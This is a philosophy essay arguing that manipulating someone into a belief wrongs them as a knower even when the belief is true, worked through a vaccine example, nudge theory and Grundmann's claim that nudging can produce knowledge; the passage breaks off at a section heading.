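# How manipulation wrongs people as knowers

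## What manipulation is and why it might wrong people as knowers

Manipulation is a form of influence that falls between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. It usually works by misusing or bypassing the way people respond to reasons. One of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation came from medical ethics, where the worry was that patients have not validly consented to treatment if a doctor manipulated them into agreeing. Philosophers have since studied manipulation in advertising, politics and software.

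Much of that work concerns people's choices, such as what they buy, how they vote and which operation they accept. But manipulation also changes what people believe, and some philosophers see this as a distinct kind of mistreatment. They argue that changing someone's belief by means other than good reasons wrongs that person as a knower, even if the new belief is true.

The philosopher Robert Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), imagines that Irving has tried and failed to give Tonya reasons for doing what he wants. He might now make her feel guilty for refusing (a guilt trip), convince her that her friends will scorn her (peer pressure), or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship (emotional blackmail). Or he might make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting). These tactics are easy to recognise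 as manipulation, but it is harder to say what they have in common.

### Three accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. A subliminal advertisement would be the clearest example if it worked the way people imagine, because it would change what viewers do without their thinking about it at all. But it is hard to say how much reasoning manipulation has to bypass. If it must bypass deliberation altogether, none of Irving's tactics qualifies, because Tonya thinks about every one of them. Requiring it to bypass only conscious deliberation would count too many things as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of testimony, which people routinely accept without consciously reasoning about it, though hardly any of it is manipulative.

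A second idea is that manipulation is trickery. Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the question at hand. The manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with baseless suspicion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects this account but describes it as the most influential one. The account has trouble with emotional blackmail. Irving really will sulk and Tonya rightly believes it, so it is hard to say what he has tricked her into.

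The view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion easily explains emotional blackmail. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course but takes it anyway, to stay on good terms. However, this view leaves out quieter kinds of manipulation, such as misdirecting someone's attention, which need not involve pressure. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

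Some philosophers respond by defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Others, including Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any strict definition will fit. The disagreement matters a little less for beliefs than for choices. Pressure is good at getting people to act or to say they agree, but the prospect of a friend sulking doesn't help anyone actually believe something. That leaves influence that either bypasses a person's reasoning or interferes with it. Researchers who test AI systems make a similar distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason, and counts persuasion as rational only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws much the same distinction but adds that researchers disagree about how to apply it.

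### Dana, Ben and the vaccine

We can compare kinds of influence using a single case. Dana mistakenly believes that a certain vaccine is dangerous. Ben knows it is safe and wants her to believe that too. He can change her mind in any of four ways.

- **Route A.** Ben explains the trial data, and Dana changes her mind.
- **Route B.** Ben explains the trial data but hides a report. The report is true, but he thinks it would mislead her into believing that the vaccine is dangerous after all.
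- **Route C.** Ben flatters Dana and shows her ugly pictures of the vaccine's opponents, until she no longer wants to share their opinion.
- **Route D.** Ben convinces Dana that she is too anxious to judge evidence, so she drops her own view and takes his.

Dana ends up with the same true belief each time. If only that belief matters, no way of reaching it is better than another, except perhaps because it is quicker.

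Route A is a clear case of rational persuasion. Route D uses the tactic from the Irving example, making someone doubt her own judgement, but applies it to a question of fact. Route C fits the trickery account because it misdirects Dana's feelings and attention, even though the belief Ben produces is true. Her distaste for the opponents' looks has no bearing on the vaccine, and she is attending to their faces when she should be attending to the trials.

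Route B is the hard case because everything Ben tells Dana is true and relevant. Hugh Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" and sets five conditions for it. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis. He sincerely holds the thesis to be true and rationally justifiable. He knows of some true information that the hearer might take as important evidence against the thesis. He deliberately withholds it for fear that it will mislead. Finally, the hearer has no compelling reason to expect him to withhold it.

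The last condition is important because if Ben sold vaccines for a living and Dana knew it, she would expect a one-sided case and could look elsewhere for the other side. Intention matters too. If Ben had only five minutes and spent them on what he took to be the strongest evidence, he would not be manipulating Dana by leaving the report out. In route B, he has time to mention it but chooses not to because he wants to control what she concludes.

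### Knowledge, wrongs and harms

To believe something is to take it to be true. Evidence is whatever bears on whether it is true. Trial data are evidence about a vaccine, for example, but a photograph of one of the vaccine's opponents is not. A belief is justified, roughly, when a person bases it on good enough evidence. Knowledge requires more than being right, since someone who correctly guesses a coin toss doesn't know the result. Philosophers have argued for decades over what else knowledge requires, but most would say that, at a minimum, the person must not have arrived at the truth by luck.

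On route A, Dana comes to know that the vaccine is safe, assuming people can learn such things from data. On route C, she has a true belief but can offer very little support for it. If asked why she now thinks the vaccine is safe, she could mention that clever people think so and that the other side looks unpleasant.

*"Knower" as an Ethical Concept* (Congdon 2018) builds on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's idea that calling someone a knower assigns them a role in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, as well as crediting them with true beliefs. If Ben regards Dana as a knower, he expects her to respond to evidence, and each may ask the other why they think what they think. Congdon argues that this standing is ethical as well as intellectual, so that recognising someone as a knower already involves recognising that one may not treat them in just any way. He grants that many philosophers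 would find this preposterous, because they think one can describe a person who holds true beliefs for the right reasons without bringing ethics into it. The disagreement matters here because Ben can mistreat Dana as a knower only if knowers have some claim to a certain kind of treatment.

It also helps to keep wrongs apart from harms. Gerry Dunne and Alkis Kotsonis, writing as Dunne and Kotsonis (2024), in *Carving at the Joints*, say that to harm people is to make them worse off and to wrong them is to breach a duty owed to them. Either can happen alone. A new restaurant with better food and lower prices may drive its neighbour out of business, which harms the neighbour's owner but does not wrong him. A trespasser who crosses someone's land and damages nothing wrongs the owner, even if the owner never finds out, but does no harm. An epistemic wrong, then, is mistreatment of someone as a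 knower, and an epistemic harm leaves someone worse off as a knower. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge, evidence and the forming of beliefs.)

Ben's case is close to the trespasser's. On route C he replaces Dana's false belief about the vaccine with a true one, which is an improvement, so if he has wronged her, it cannot be because he left her mistaken about the vaccine. She may have suffered in other ways. On route D, for instance, she could lose confidence in her judgement about many other things. But the claim that Ben wrongs her does not depend on such harm, and Meluvor (2025), in *Against Epistemic Harm*, even doubts that intrinsically epistemic harm exists.

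The phrase "wronged as a knower" comes from Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice. In *Testimonial Injustice* (2007), she describes how prejudice can wrong a speaker "specifically in her capacity as a knower". One of her examples is from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her with a remark about female intuition and facts. Marge tries to share what she knows, and he gives her less credibility than she deserves because she is a woman.

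Marge is a speaker whom nobody believes, whereas Dana is a hearer whose belief Ben is trying to change. Ben also need not be prejudiced against any group Dana belongs to. So the phrase does not automatically apply to manipulation, but Breakey gives a reason to extend it. A persuader who hides evidence has decided that he knows better, and he substitutes his own reasoning for the hearer's without telling her. This undermines or ignores her "status as a knower". Where no prejudice is involved, Breakey prefers the term "epistemic immorality" and keeps "injustice" for the political cases, which seems sensible. Marge and Dana are alike in that someone has failed to take them seriously as people who can handle evidence, Marge when she offers it and Dana when she ought to receive it.

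### The central argument

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. People have a claim on others that attempts to change their beliefs work through their reasons, by giving them considerations that bear on the truth and that they can weigh.
2. Manipulation attempts to change people's beliefs in some other way.
3. Whoever breaks this claim wrongs the person as a knower, whether or not the resulting belief is true.
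4. So manipulating someone into a belief wrongs that person as a knower, even if the belief is true.

Breakey comes close to this when he writes that people can respond to reasons, so anyone who wants to change their minds can supply reasons and evidence instead of using underhand methods. But he defends the conclusion only for route B, the route where premise 2 looks shaky, because Ben gives Dana only evidence, and that evidence changes her mind. Either route B is not manipulation, or working through someone's reasons must mean more than supplying some of them, and might also require not rigging which reasons the person gets.

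Premise 1, by contrast, may forbid too much as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who dress up for a job interview. A good suit is almost no evidence of what a candidate is like on ordinary days, yet candidates wear suits to make an impression, and it would be odd to accuse them of wronging the panel. A defender of the argument has to narrow the claim, perhaps by considering what people can expect and would accept, or else concede that it is often very weak.

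The conclusion is also more modest than it may sound. Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the circumstances. If Tonya has hidden a bomb and Irving is the interrogator trying to find it, he had better manipulate her if nothing else works. Many would add that he should still prefer a clean method if he has one, and this is the mark of a pro tanto wrong: an act that is wrong to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh it. Marcia Baron defends a more permissive view on which there is only a presumption against manipulation. In some settings, such as a feint in a game, the presumption lapses and there is no wrong at all. When it stands, the wrong is still only pro tanto. The central argument needs no more than this. Ben might be justified in taking route C during an epidemic and still owe Dana an apology. (Dunne and Kotsonis, who tie wrongs to duties that hold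 all things considered, would have to describe that case differently.)

Other explanations of why manipulation is wrong are that it harms people, undermines their personal autonomy, or treats them as things to be operated. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) combines a Kantian appeal to agency and dignity with a welfarist worry that outsiders choose badly for others.

Premise 2 depends on what changed the person's mind, which can be difficult to establish for milder influences such as doxastic nudges, which make a belief more likely without relying on the strength of the reasons. Premise 1 requires influence to work through reasons, and this requirement needs a basis. The two obvious candidates are Dana's epistemic autonomy, meaning her governing of her own beliefs, and a duty that Ben owes to her in particular. The requirement may also be too narrow. Irving manipulates Tonya's feelings and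 choices as well as her beliefs, and if he wrongs her in the same way throughout, a claim about belief alone cannot fully explain the wrong.

According to premise 3, a true belief does not cancel the wrong. This is harder to maintain if flattery can lead Dana to know that the vaccine is safe, because she then has what a knower wants and can complain only about how she got it. The premise also locates the wrong in her standing as a knower, so the natural comparison is with the clearest mistreatment of that kind: gaslighting, lasting damage to self-trust, and the injustices Fricker described. The conclusion matters in practice when argument is slow to correct a false belief or fails to correct it. It also raises a question that premise 1 leaves open, which is who must answer for a person's claim on others when an AI assistant does the manipulating.

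## Checking whether a belief was changed by reasons

The second premise of the central argument is that manipulation changes beliefs by some means other than the person's reasons. To apply this premise to a particular case, we have to find out what changed the person's mind, and asking her may not settle this. On route C, for example, Dana might sincerely say that she thought it over again and changed her mind.

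### Fast and slow thinking

Psychological research on nudges seems to offer a test. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) takes as standard Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's definition of a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria might put healthy food at eye level. Customers learn nothing new about the food, but more of them are supposed to order it.

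Thaler and Sunstein explain nudges using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast thinking, which is automatic and mostly unconscious, and slow thinking, which is deliberate. Nudges supposedly trigger fast thinking and so bypass slow thinking. This suggests a simple rule that reasons changed a person's belief if she deliberated, but not if the new belief just came to her.

The rule gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. In *Nudging for judging that p*, Oscar Piedrahita and Matthew Vermaire (2025) describe someone who casually takes a new iPhone out of his pocket during a conversation and holds it where his friend can see it. She immediately and automatically believes that he has the new iPhone, without deliberating. Her belief is still rational, because she can see the phone.

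Thinking slowly is no guarantee either. On route B, Dana could spend a whole evening working through the trial data and still not have the missing report. Breakey points out that someone in her position can't escape by taking a deep breath and looking at the question more objectively, because the persuader has interfered with her reasoning itself.

A belief can be based on reasons even if a nudge appears somewhere in its history. Suppose a customer picks the vegetarian dish because the cafeteria put it at eye level. The cafeteria nudged his choice, but his belief that he picked the vegetarian dish is based on seeing it on his tray.

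### Do nudges give reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the idea of bypassing is a mistake. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose job is to respond to reasons of that kind. A mechanism can do this job without conscious reflection. It can also sometimes fail and still be a reasoning mechanism, much as a careful argument can reach a false conclusion when its premises are false.

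Levy usually argues that a nudge gives people a reason by working as implicit testimony. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they object seems to be recommending the plan, and it is sensible to give a recommendation some weight. *Framing provides reasons* (Levy 2022) treats framing the same way. The choice of description may itself be testimony, so someone who changes their preference when the same facts are described differently may be responding to a reason, even though the change looks irrational.

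One of Levy's examples is an experiment on lung specialists. Researchers described a patient and asked the doctors whether they would order a CT scan, and 54% said they would. Other doctors heard that a colleague had already ordered the scan but that nobody had performed it yet, and 71% of them let it go ahead rather than cancel it. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the symptoms call for. He is surely right that it is some evidence, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is enough to justify a difference of 17 percentage points.

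Levy's view is most convincing about the choice of messenger. Suppose Fox News reported that someone had fabricated the stories about Barack Obama's birthplace. Viewers who would dismiss this correction from another channel might accept it from Fox. They would be getting better evidence, because a source that speaks against its own interest probably has strong grounds, even if picking the channel for that purpose may look like a trick. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy gives the name "nudges to reason" to nudges that change minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence.

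Thomas Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that some nudges can be understood as testimony but thinks that most cannot. People often stick with a default because changing it takes effort, regardless of what the default might be evidence of. Describing an option as a loss puts people off it, although avoiding a loss is worth no more than making a gain of the same size. And when a question is hard, people often answer an easier one about their feelings instead, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. For example, a voter who can't tell which candidate is best may choose the one he likes most.

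In Grundmann's main example, John, a charismatic party leader, has committed a murder, and a court has convicted him on overwhelming evidence. His followers refuse to believe it. Alicia, who handles the court's public relations, frames the story to make him seem suspicious and chooses photographs in which he looks unpleasant, even ugly. Most of the followers come to believe he is guilty. They had good evidence of his guilt all along, but Grundmann says Alicia's methods would have worked even if they had no evidence.

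Levy answered that defaults and frames are recommendations and that people who go by their feelings are receiving testimony from themselves. In a reply to his critics, Grundmann (2021) objected that loss frames also work when someone merely reads about a hypothetical case, with no speaker to recommend anything. He added that countries where people are organ donors unless they opt out have far more donors than countries where politicians and doctors have appealed for donors for years, which would be odd if a default were only an implicit appeal. He thought testimony from oneself was just a metaphor. A bad feeling about John may be a cue that sometimes goes with guilt, but one can't infer guilt from it.

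The last point is weaker than it looks. Grundmann makes a similar point about judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. On this view, ease of recall is only a cue, because something can be easy to recall without being common. Piedrahita and Vermaire reply that ease of recall is still evidence, because common things come up more often and so, other things being equal, are easier to remember. By the same reasoning, a feeling about someone could be evidence if such feelings tended to be accurate. The followers' feelings don't qualify because they came from photographs that Alicia chose for their ugliness, and there are ugly photographs of innocent men too.

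Much of Grundmann's other evidence concerns behaviour. He cites Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judged the lengths of lines and agreed with Asch's confederates 37% of the time when the confederates gave an obviously wrong answer. These people may have gone along with the group without believing it. Organ donation raises a similar doubt. Piedrahita and Vermaire also use it against Levy, but they acknowledge that an opt-out policy plausibly affects what people do without first giving them any belief. So it is good evidence that a nudge can work without reasons, but weaker evidence that a nudge can change a belief without them. John's followers do change their beliefs, but their case is hypothetical.

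In *Response to Commentators*, Levy still maintains that nudges simply provide recommendations, though he allows that some of the mechanisms behind our beliefs may not be rational. People tend to believe a claim more after hearing it several times, and Levy finds this reasonable because a familiar claim has probably come from many sources. It is less reasonable when one advertiser is behind all the repetitions. Replying to a critic, Levy says he is confident that people would give a default less weight if they learned that someone had set it at random, at least on matters they care about. Grundmann, however, expects that customers who know a supermarket places its products at random would still slightly prefer the ones at eye level.

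Both predictions could come true, in which case Levy and Grundmann would disagree mainly about how much of the effect the evidence explains. Grundmann calls his verdict tentative and agrees with Levy that the question needs more empirical research.

### What a doxastic nudge is

Piedrahita and Vermaire take this question of amount and build a definition on it. On their account, Ben doxastically nudges Dana towards a belief if and only if three things hold:

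1. He makes her more likely to have the belief by intervening in her circumstances.
2. She keeps her rational control over the belief.
3. The rational force of the intervention does not explain its effect.

The second condition, adapted from Grundmann, requires that Dana can still revise the belief if she meets new evidence. It excludes brainwashing, hypnosis and electrical pulses to the brain. The third condition separates a nudge from ordinary reason-giving. Showing a friend a phone isn't a nudge, because seeing it fully justifies what she then believes.

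A nudge can supply some reasons and still meet the third condition, since almost anything supplies some. People need iron and cars contain it, which is technically a reason to eat a car. In Piedrahita and Vermaire's example, a campaign hires a well-liked actor to read a political advertisement. If the actor seems trustworthy, his willingness to read the lines is slight evidence that they are true. But the campaign is paying for his reassuring voice and the kindly characters he has played, and the advertisement is a nudge if these persuade viewers far more than the slight evidence could, as the campaign hopes.

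The actor would be a problem for Grundmann's own definition. It requires a doxastic nudge to leave the represented facts unchanged, but viewers of the advertisement learn that the actor appears in it. People learn something even from Alicia's photographs, namely that ugly photographs of John exist. Almost every influence on belief adds some information, so the useful question is whether that information explains the change in belief.

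A doxastic nudge is not automatically manipulation. Piedrahita and Vermaire allow that people can nudge by accident, and they don't think the definition settles whether any particular nudge is wrong. Some nudges even help reasons do their work. Suppose a television is showing frightening pictures of needles while Dana tries to read the trial data, and Ben switches it off. Switching off a television is no evidence about vaccines. If Dana now believes that the vaccine is safe, though, she believes it because of the data, which she can finally concentrate on. Piedrahita and Vermaire call this sort of influence an enabling nudge. So once one has found a nudge, it is still worth asking what the resulting belief rests on. (Whether a nudged belief can amount to knowledge is a further problem.)

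### Comparing the effect with the evidence

The third condition becomes clearer with numbers. How strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim depends on how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This number is the likelihood ratio. To find out how far someone's confidence should move, one turns it into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

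Suppose a viewer is 30% confident in a politician's claim that crime has fallen, so her odds are 3 to 7. She then sees an actor endorse the claim, and he is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Her odds should double to 6 to 7, a confidence of 6/13, or about 46%.

If the advertisement leaves her 75% confident, her odds are now 3 to 1. For evidence alone to raise them that far, the endorsement would have to be seven times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Her confidence rose by 45 percentage points and the evidence accounts for about 16 of them, so most of the change needs another explanation, such as the actor's voice.

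All of this depends on the ratio of two, which is open to question. An actor who reads whatever he is paid to read would endorse the claim whether or not it was true, so the ratio would be close to one and the viewer should stay near 30%. An actor known for turning down dishonest scripts might justify a ratio of five, which would take her to 68%. Two sensible viewers who know different things about the actor could therefore rightly change their beliefs by different amounts. The starting figure is uncertain too, because few people have a percentage in mind until a researcher asks for one. The advertisement may also remind a viewer of something she already knew about crime, in which case her own evidence accounts for part of the change.

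It sometimes helps to work backwards from the change in belief to the evidence needed to justify it. To defend a move from 30% to 75%, someone would have to argue that the endorsement was seven times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. If nobody can defend that ratio for a paid actor's endorsement, there is no need to work out the exact figure. Had the viewer moved only to 50%, the required ratio would have been about 2.3, and it would be unwise to accuse anyone of manipulation.

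Comparing two groups can reduce some of the guesswork. One group could watch the actor's advertisement while the other only learned that he had agreed to read those lines. Both would have much the same evidence about the claim, so if the first group became much more confident in it, the performance would be the likely cause. Piedrahita and Vermaire draw this contrast when they say the campaign hopes to do better than it would by reliably informing people that it had hired him.

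The same method works for framing. Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Better Beliefs*, imagine a patient asking about a serious operation. The doctor may say that ninety of a hundred patients are still alive after five years, or that ten of a hundred are dead within five years. The statistics are the same, but the first answer makes the operation sound safe and the second makes it sound dangerous. Levy could reasonably say that the doctor's choice of words hints at what she recommends. One could test this by comparing two groups of patients who each hear one version with a third group who hear both versions and her open recommendation. If her choice of words alone affected patients' beliefs more than the open recommendation did, a hidden recommendation could hardly be the whole explanation.

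Real conversations have no comparison groups, and Piedrahita and Vermaire grant that it can be hard to tell in a given case whether someone is nudging or giving evidence. They also admit that their definition would cover very little if people responded to nearly everything in strict proportion to its evidential force, though they consider this unlikely. Even if they are right, many everyday cases will remain hard to judge, and the test will be most useful for detecting large effects from very weak evidence.

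### True evidence, carefully selected

The comparison cannot detect the kind of influence Ben has on route B, where he gives Dana only true and relevant evidence and she may respond to it perfectly.

Suppose Dana starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. There are four reports, which we assume for simplicity are independent. Three favour the vaccine's safety, each by 3 to 1, and the fourth counts against it by 3 to 1. The three favourable reports multiply her odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the fourth divides them by 3.

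| What Dana takes into account | Odds that the vaccine is safe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All four reports at their proper weight | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| The three favourable reports only | 27 to 1 | about 96% |
| All four, but with the fourth weighed at 50 to 1 against | 27 to 50 | about 35% |

Ben shows her three reports and she becomes 96% confident, which is exactly what three such reports support. But all the evidence they have between them supports only 90% confidence. She thinks her chance of being wrong is about one in 28, when it is really one in ten.

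The last row shows Ben's excuse. He fears that the fourth report would alarm Dana and that she would give it far too much weight. If she treated it as counting 50 to 1 against the vaccine, she would end up at 35% and probably refuse the injection. Hiding the report leaves her confidence six points too high, while showing it might leave her confidence 55 points too low. Someone who cares only about the accuracy of her belief would hide the report.

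Breakey nevertheless counts this as manipulation if it meets his five conditions, the last of which is that Dana has no compelling reason to expect Ben to hide anything. The conditions don't require Ben to search his memory for everything that might trouble her. He also wouldn't be manipulating her if he only wanted a good discussion, wasn't trying to win her over, and left the report out because he considered it a red herring. He may give the better evidence more prominence, but he may not put the report in the fine print so that she misses it. And he can't use having only five minutes as an excuse if they talk for hours or keep writing to each other.

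The condition about expectations best separates innocent cases from guilty ones. Jurors know that courts keep certain evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Everyone expects politicians and salespeople to present one side, though they still mustn't lie. In an open quarrel, nobody expects help from an opponent. A scientist can leave out conspiracy theories because people know what sort of evidence scientists use.

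The example of the four reports shows why expectations make such a difference. If Dana knows that there are four reports and that Ben shows people only the favourable ones, she can infer from seeing three that the fourth is unfavourable. If she can also guess how much weight it should carry, she can arrive at 90% without reading it. Even if she doesn't know how many reports there are, she knows to ask whether there are others.

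Roles are often less clear than this. A newspaper columnist may have an obvious political slant but no duty to defend one side, and some deal fairly with the best arguments against their views. A doctor may want to persuade a patient to accept a treatment, but she also needs his informed consent, so he may expect her to tell him anything he would find relevant. Someone whose best friend sells cars might reasonably hope that the friendship comes first. Breakey thinks that rational manipulation is possible in all these cases, even if the persuader finds his own role obvious, because the hearer has no compelling reason to expect a one-sided account.

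### Why hiding the report might be wrong

Breakey's first reason for thinking that Ben wrongs Dana is that she hasn't agreed to let him leave out evidence. People who discuss a question normally want to decide it on all the evidence they would find relevant. Ben's case is convincing partly because he seems to be giving Dana all of that evidence, and it would be much less convincing if he told her he was leaving some out.

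The second reason is that Ben has put his own reasoning in place of Dana's, which Breakey classes as disrespect for her epistemic autonomy. Breakey adds that her new belief is fragile, because she may drop it when she comes across the report, and she may stop trusting Ben as well. Whatever would have made her overreact to the report is still there. Ben may also have misjudged the report, and he has denied Dana the chance to catch the mistake.

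Another reason is personal autonomy, her right to run her own life. Even if Ben reasons much better than she does, he isn't entitled to rule her thoughts, and her later decisions will be less fully her own if they depend on a belief he arranged for her. Breakey also thinks that people value inquiring for themselves and want true beliefs for more than their usefulness. These last two reasons will persuade only those who already give autonomy some weight apart from accuracy. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on that, since even someone who cares only about getting the right answer might object that Ben presented part of the evidence as the whole.

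One of the three objections Breakey considers is that most people put up with advertisers' catchy jingles and attractive models, which offer no reasons, so we shouldn't be harder on Ben, who at least offers evidence. Breakey answers that people expect such things from advertisers and can step back from them, whereas Dana doesn't know she needs to step back, and it wouldn't help her if she did.

Another objection is that Dana is responsible for her own beliefs and could have looked for more evidence. But she doesn't know that anything is missing. Victims of lies could often have checked the facts too, and we still blame the liar. The objection does succeed when Ben knows she has already read the report, since she can then bring it up herself.

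The objection that true beliefs are important is harder to answer. A false belief about a vaccine can lead to deaths, and in the example above, hiding the report leaves Dana much closer to the truth. Breakey concedes that manipulation might be justified in rare and urgent cases with very high stakes. In ordinary life, he says, good consequences don't entitle us to override someone's consent and autonomy, and he sees no reason to make an exception here. This reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks good consequences sometimes do entitle us to override them.

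Ben has compared hiding the report with handing it over and saying nothing, but he could also hand it over and explain why it counts only 3 to 1. If Dana accepts the explanation, she ends up at 90%, which is more accurate than the 96% she would reach if he hid the report. His excuse for hiding it holds only if the explanation would fail, and he hasn't tried it. Breakey observes that people tend to overrate their own rationality and are quick to think others easily misled, so Ben should be wary of his prediction that Dana would misjudge the report.

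The philosopher Stephen John has argued that climate scientists have reason to hide some of their ordinary practices, because the public has an unrealistic picture of science and loses confidence in true findings when it sees how scientists work. Breakey regards this as a proposal for rational manipulation across a whole system. Unlike a lawyer's one-sidedness, which is public knowledge, John's policy would work only if people didn't know about it.

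Teachers leave out true things that would confuse children, and strictly speaking, some of these omissions meet all five conditions. Breakey doesn't think these omissions are wrong, because respect for autonomy requires less in the case of children and because good teaching eventually enables children to judge for themselves what their teachers left out.

### Judging Ben's routes

Route A passes if Dana's confidence rises about as far as the trial data warrant, whether she studies the figures for an hour or sees the point at once from a good chart. But presenting data is not enough. If Ben wore a white coat while explaining the trials, and Dana would have accepted any chart from a man in a white coat, the data influenced her belief less than they appeared to.

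Route C fails. The vaccine's opponents would look the same whether or not it was safe, so their photographs have a likelihood ratio of one and should not change Dana's confidence that it is safe. An opponent of the vaccine could use ugly pictures of its supporters just as effectively. If Ben says that clever people like her trust the vaccine, their opinion may be slight evidence, but the compliment is not evidence at all. Levy might add that Ben's choice of pictures reveals his own opinion, which is worth something to Dana. But Ben could have told her his opinion. He used the pictures because he expected them to have a greater effect, and his testimony can't explain the extra effect.

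To handle Route B, premise 2 needs the repair suggested earlier, so that it covers the selection of the evidence as well as Dana's response to it. Ben used his own judgement to decide what evidence Dana would have, because he expected her judgement to give the wrong answer.

The distortion is small, six points in the direction the evidence already pointed, so this may be a minor wrong. Ben could easily have avoided it by telling Dana that there was a fourth report, that he thought it misleading, and that she was welcome to see it. She would then have known that she had only part of the evidence, and could have decided whether to read the rest.

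## Checking whether a manipulated belief can be knowledge

On route C, Dana ends up with a true belief, so if Ben wrongs her as a knower, her complaint might be that the belief isn't knowledge. Looking at ugly pictures of the people who oppose a vaccine would be a strange way to come to know that it is safe. Grundmann has argued, however, that people can gain knowledge in much this way, provided that the right person chooses the pictures.

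### Does Mia know that John is guilty?

Grundmann calls his story about the convicted party leader Political Loyalty. The members of John's party had overwhelming evidence of his guilt, but loyalty and his charm kept them from accepting it. Alicia, who knew he was guilty, then convinced most of them with her slanted story and unflattering photographs. She was deliberately using another bias to counter theirs.

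Mia is one of the members she persuaded. The photographs have made Mia dislike John, and without noticing it, she lets this dislike convince her that he is guilty. He is guilty, but does Mia know that he is?

Evidentialists would deny that Mia knows John is guilty. They think knowledge requires both having good evidence for a claim (propositional justification) and believing the claim because of that evidence (doxastic justification). Mia has had good evidence since the trial, but the photographs are the reason she believes John is guilty.

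Virtue theorists would also say no, because they think of knowledge as success that comes from skill. An archer deserves no credit for hitting the target if a gust of wind blew her bad shot onto it. In the same way, a knower has to reach the truth through her own competence. Judging guilt by looks isn't a competence, because Mia would be wrong whenever a murderer was handsome. Any credit for her being right would go to Alicia.

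Safety theorists ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief. A lucky guess fails this test. On Grundmann's version, a belief is safe if and only if the method that produced it yields only true beliefs, both in the actual situation and in those that could easily have occurred instead. He thinks knowledge is just safe belief, though he acknowledges that few philosophers go that far. Many think a knower also needs competence, and some doubt that knowledge has to be safe.

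Safety theorists' verdict on Mia's belief should depend on the method she used to form it. If she was judging people by how they look in photographs, her belief is unsafe, because someone with a grudge against an innocent man could photograph him to make him look guilty, and the same method would lead her to believe he was.

### Counting the nudger as part of the method

Grundmann replies that a method can include things outside the believer's head. He adapts an example about the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a clock. Russell comes downstairs every morning at exactly 8:15 and reads the time off his grandfather clock. The clock works normally on even days of the month, but on odd days a demon stops it at 8:15 and starts it again later. Russell therefore forms a true belief every morning, but Grundmann thinks Russell knows the time only on even days.

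Nothing in Russell's mind explains the difference. If his method were simply reading the clock, it would be unsafe every day of the month, since he might have come down a few minutes late on an odd day and read the wrong time. Grundmann says that to get the right answer, we have to treat reading a working clock and reading a stopped clock as different methods.

His argument about Mia then goes like this.

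1. A person knows something if her belief in it is safe.
2. A belief is safe if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one.
3. A method can include parts of the believer's surroundings, as it does in Russell's case.
4. Mia's method was to form beliefs under Alicia's guidance.
5. That method could not easily have produced a false belief.
6. So Mia knows that John is guilty.

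Under step 5, Alicia must normally know the truth about the matter, she must want Mia to believe it, and her nudging must be systematic and effective. A nudger who flipped a coin to decide whether to promote the truth or a lie could not pass on knowledge, even when the toss led her to promote the truth. Grundmann says "normally" because of examples like Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher, who reliably teaches her pupils evolution without believing in it.

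Grundmann also requires that Mia have no undefeated evidence against what Alicia nudges her to believe. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater, and the term also covers reasons to distrust the way one came to a belief. Mia meets this condition, since the evidence she has been ignoring supports John's guilt. But if a journalist told her that the court had picked the ugliest photographs of John it could find, she would have good reason to distrust her reaction to them and would lose any knowledge she had gained from them. If the journalist added that Alicia knows all about the case and promotes only true verdicts, Mia might regain the knowledge, but it would then be based on Alicia's expertise, and she would no longer need the photographs. So if manipulation does produce knowledge, that knowledge often depends on the person not finding out how she got it.

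Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Grundmann admits that methods might include some of our surroundings without including the person who nudges us, and that he would need a further argument to show that they include that person. He also reports that a referee disputed his verdict on the clock. Even if we accept that verdict, the clock case differs from Mia's. Russell gets excellent evidence by reading a working clock, while Alicia's photographs give Mia no evidence about the murder. The clock example shows that the quality of a source can affect whether someone has knowledge, but not that a good source makes evidence unnecessary.

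Grundmann concludes that if knowledge is safe belief, and if belief-forming methods include the nudger in the right way, then it is possible to nudge someone to knowledge. He reaches a similar conclusion about justified belief, which he says requires a reliable method rather than a perfectly safe one. He treats whether anyone should nudge people in this way as a completely independent question.

### Alicia's reliability

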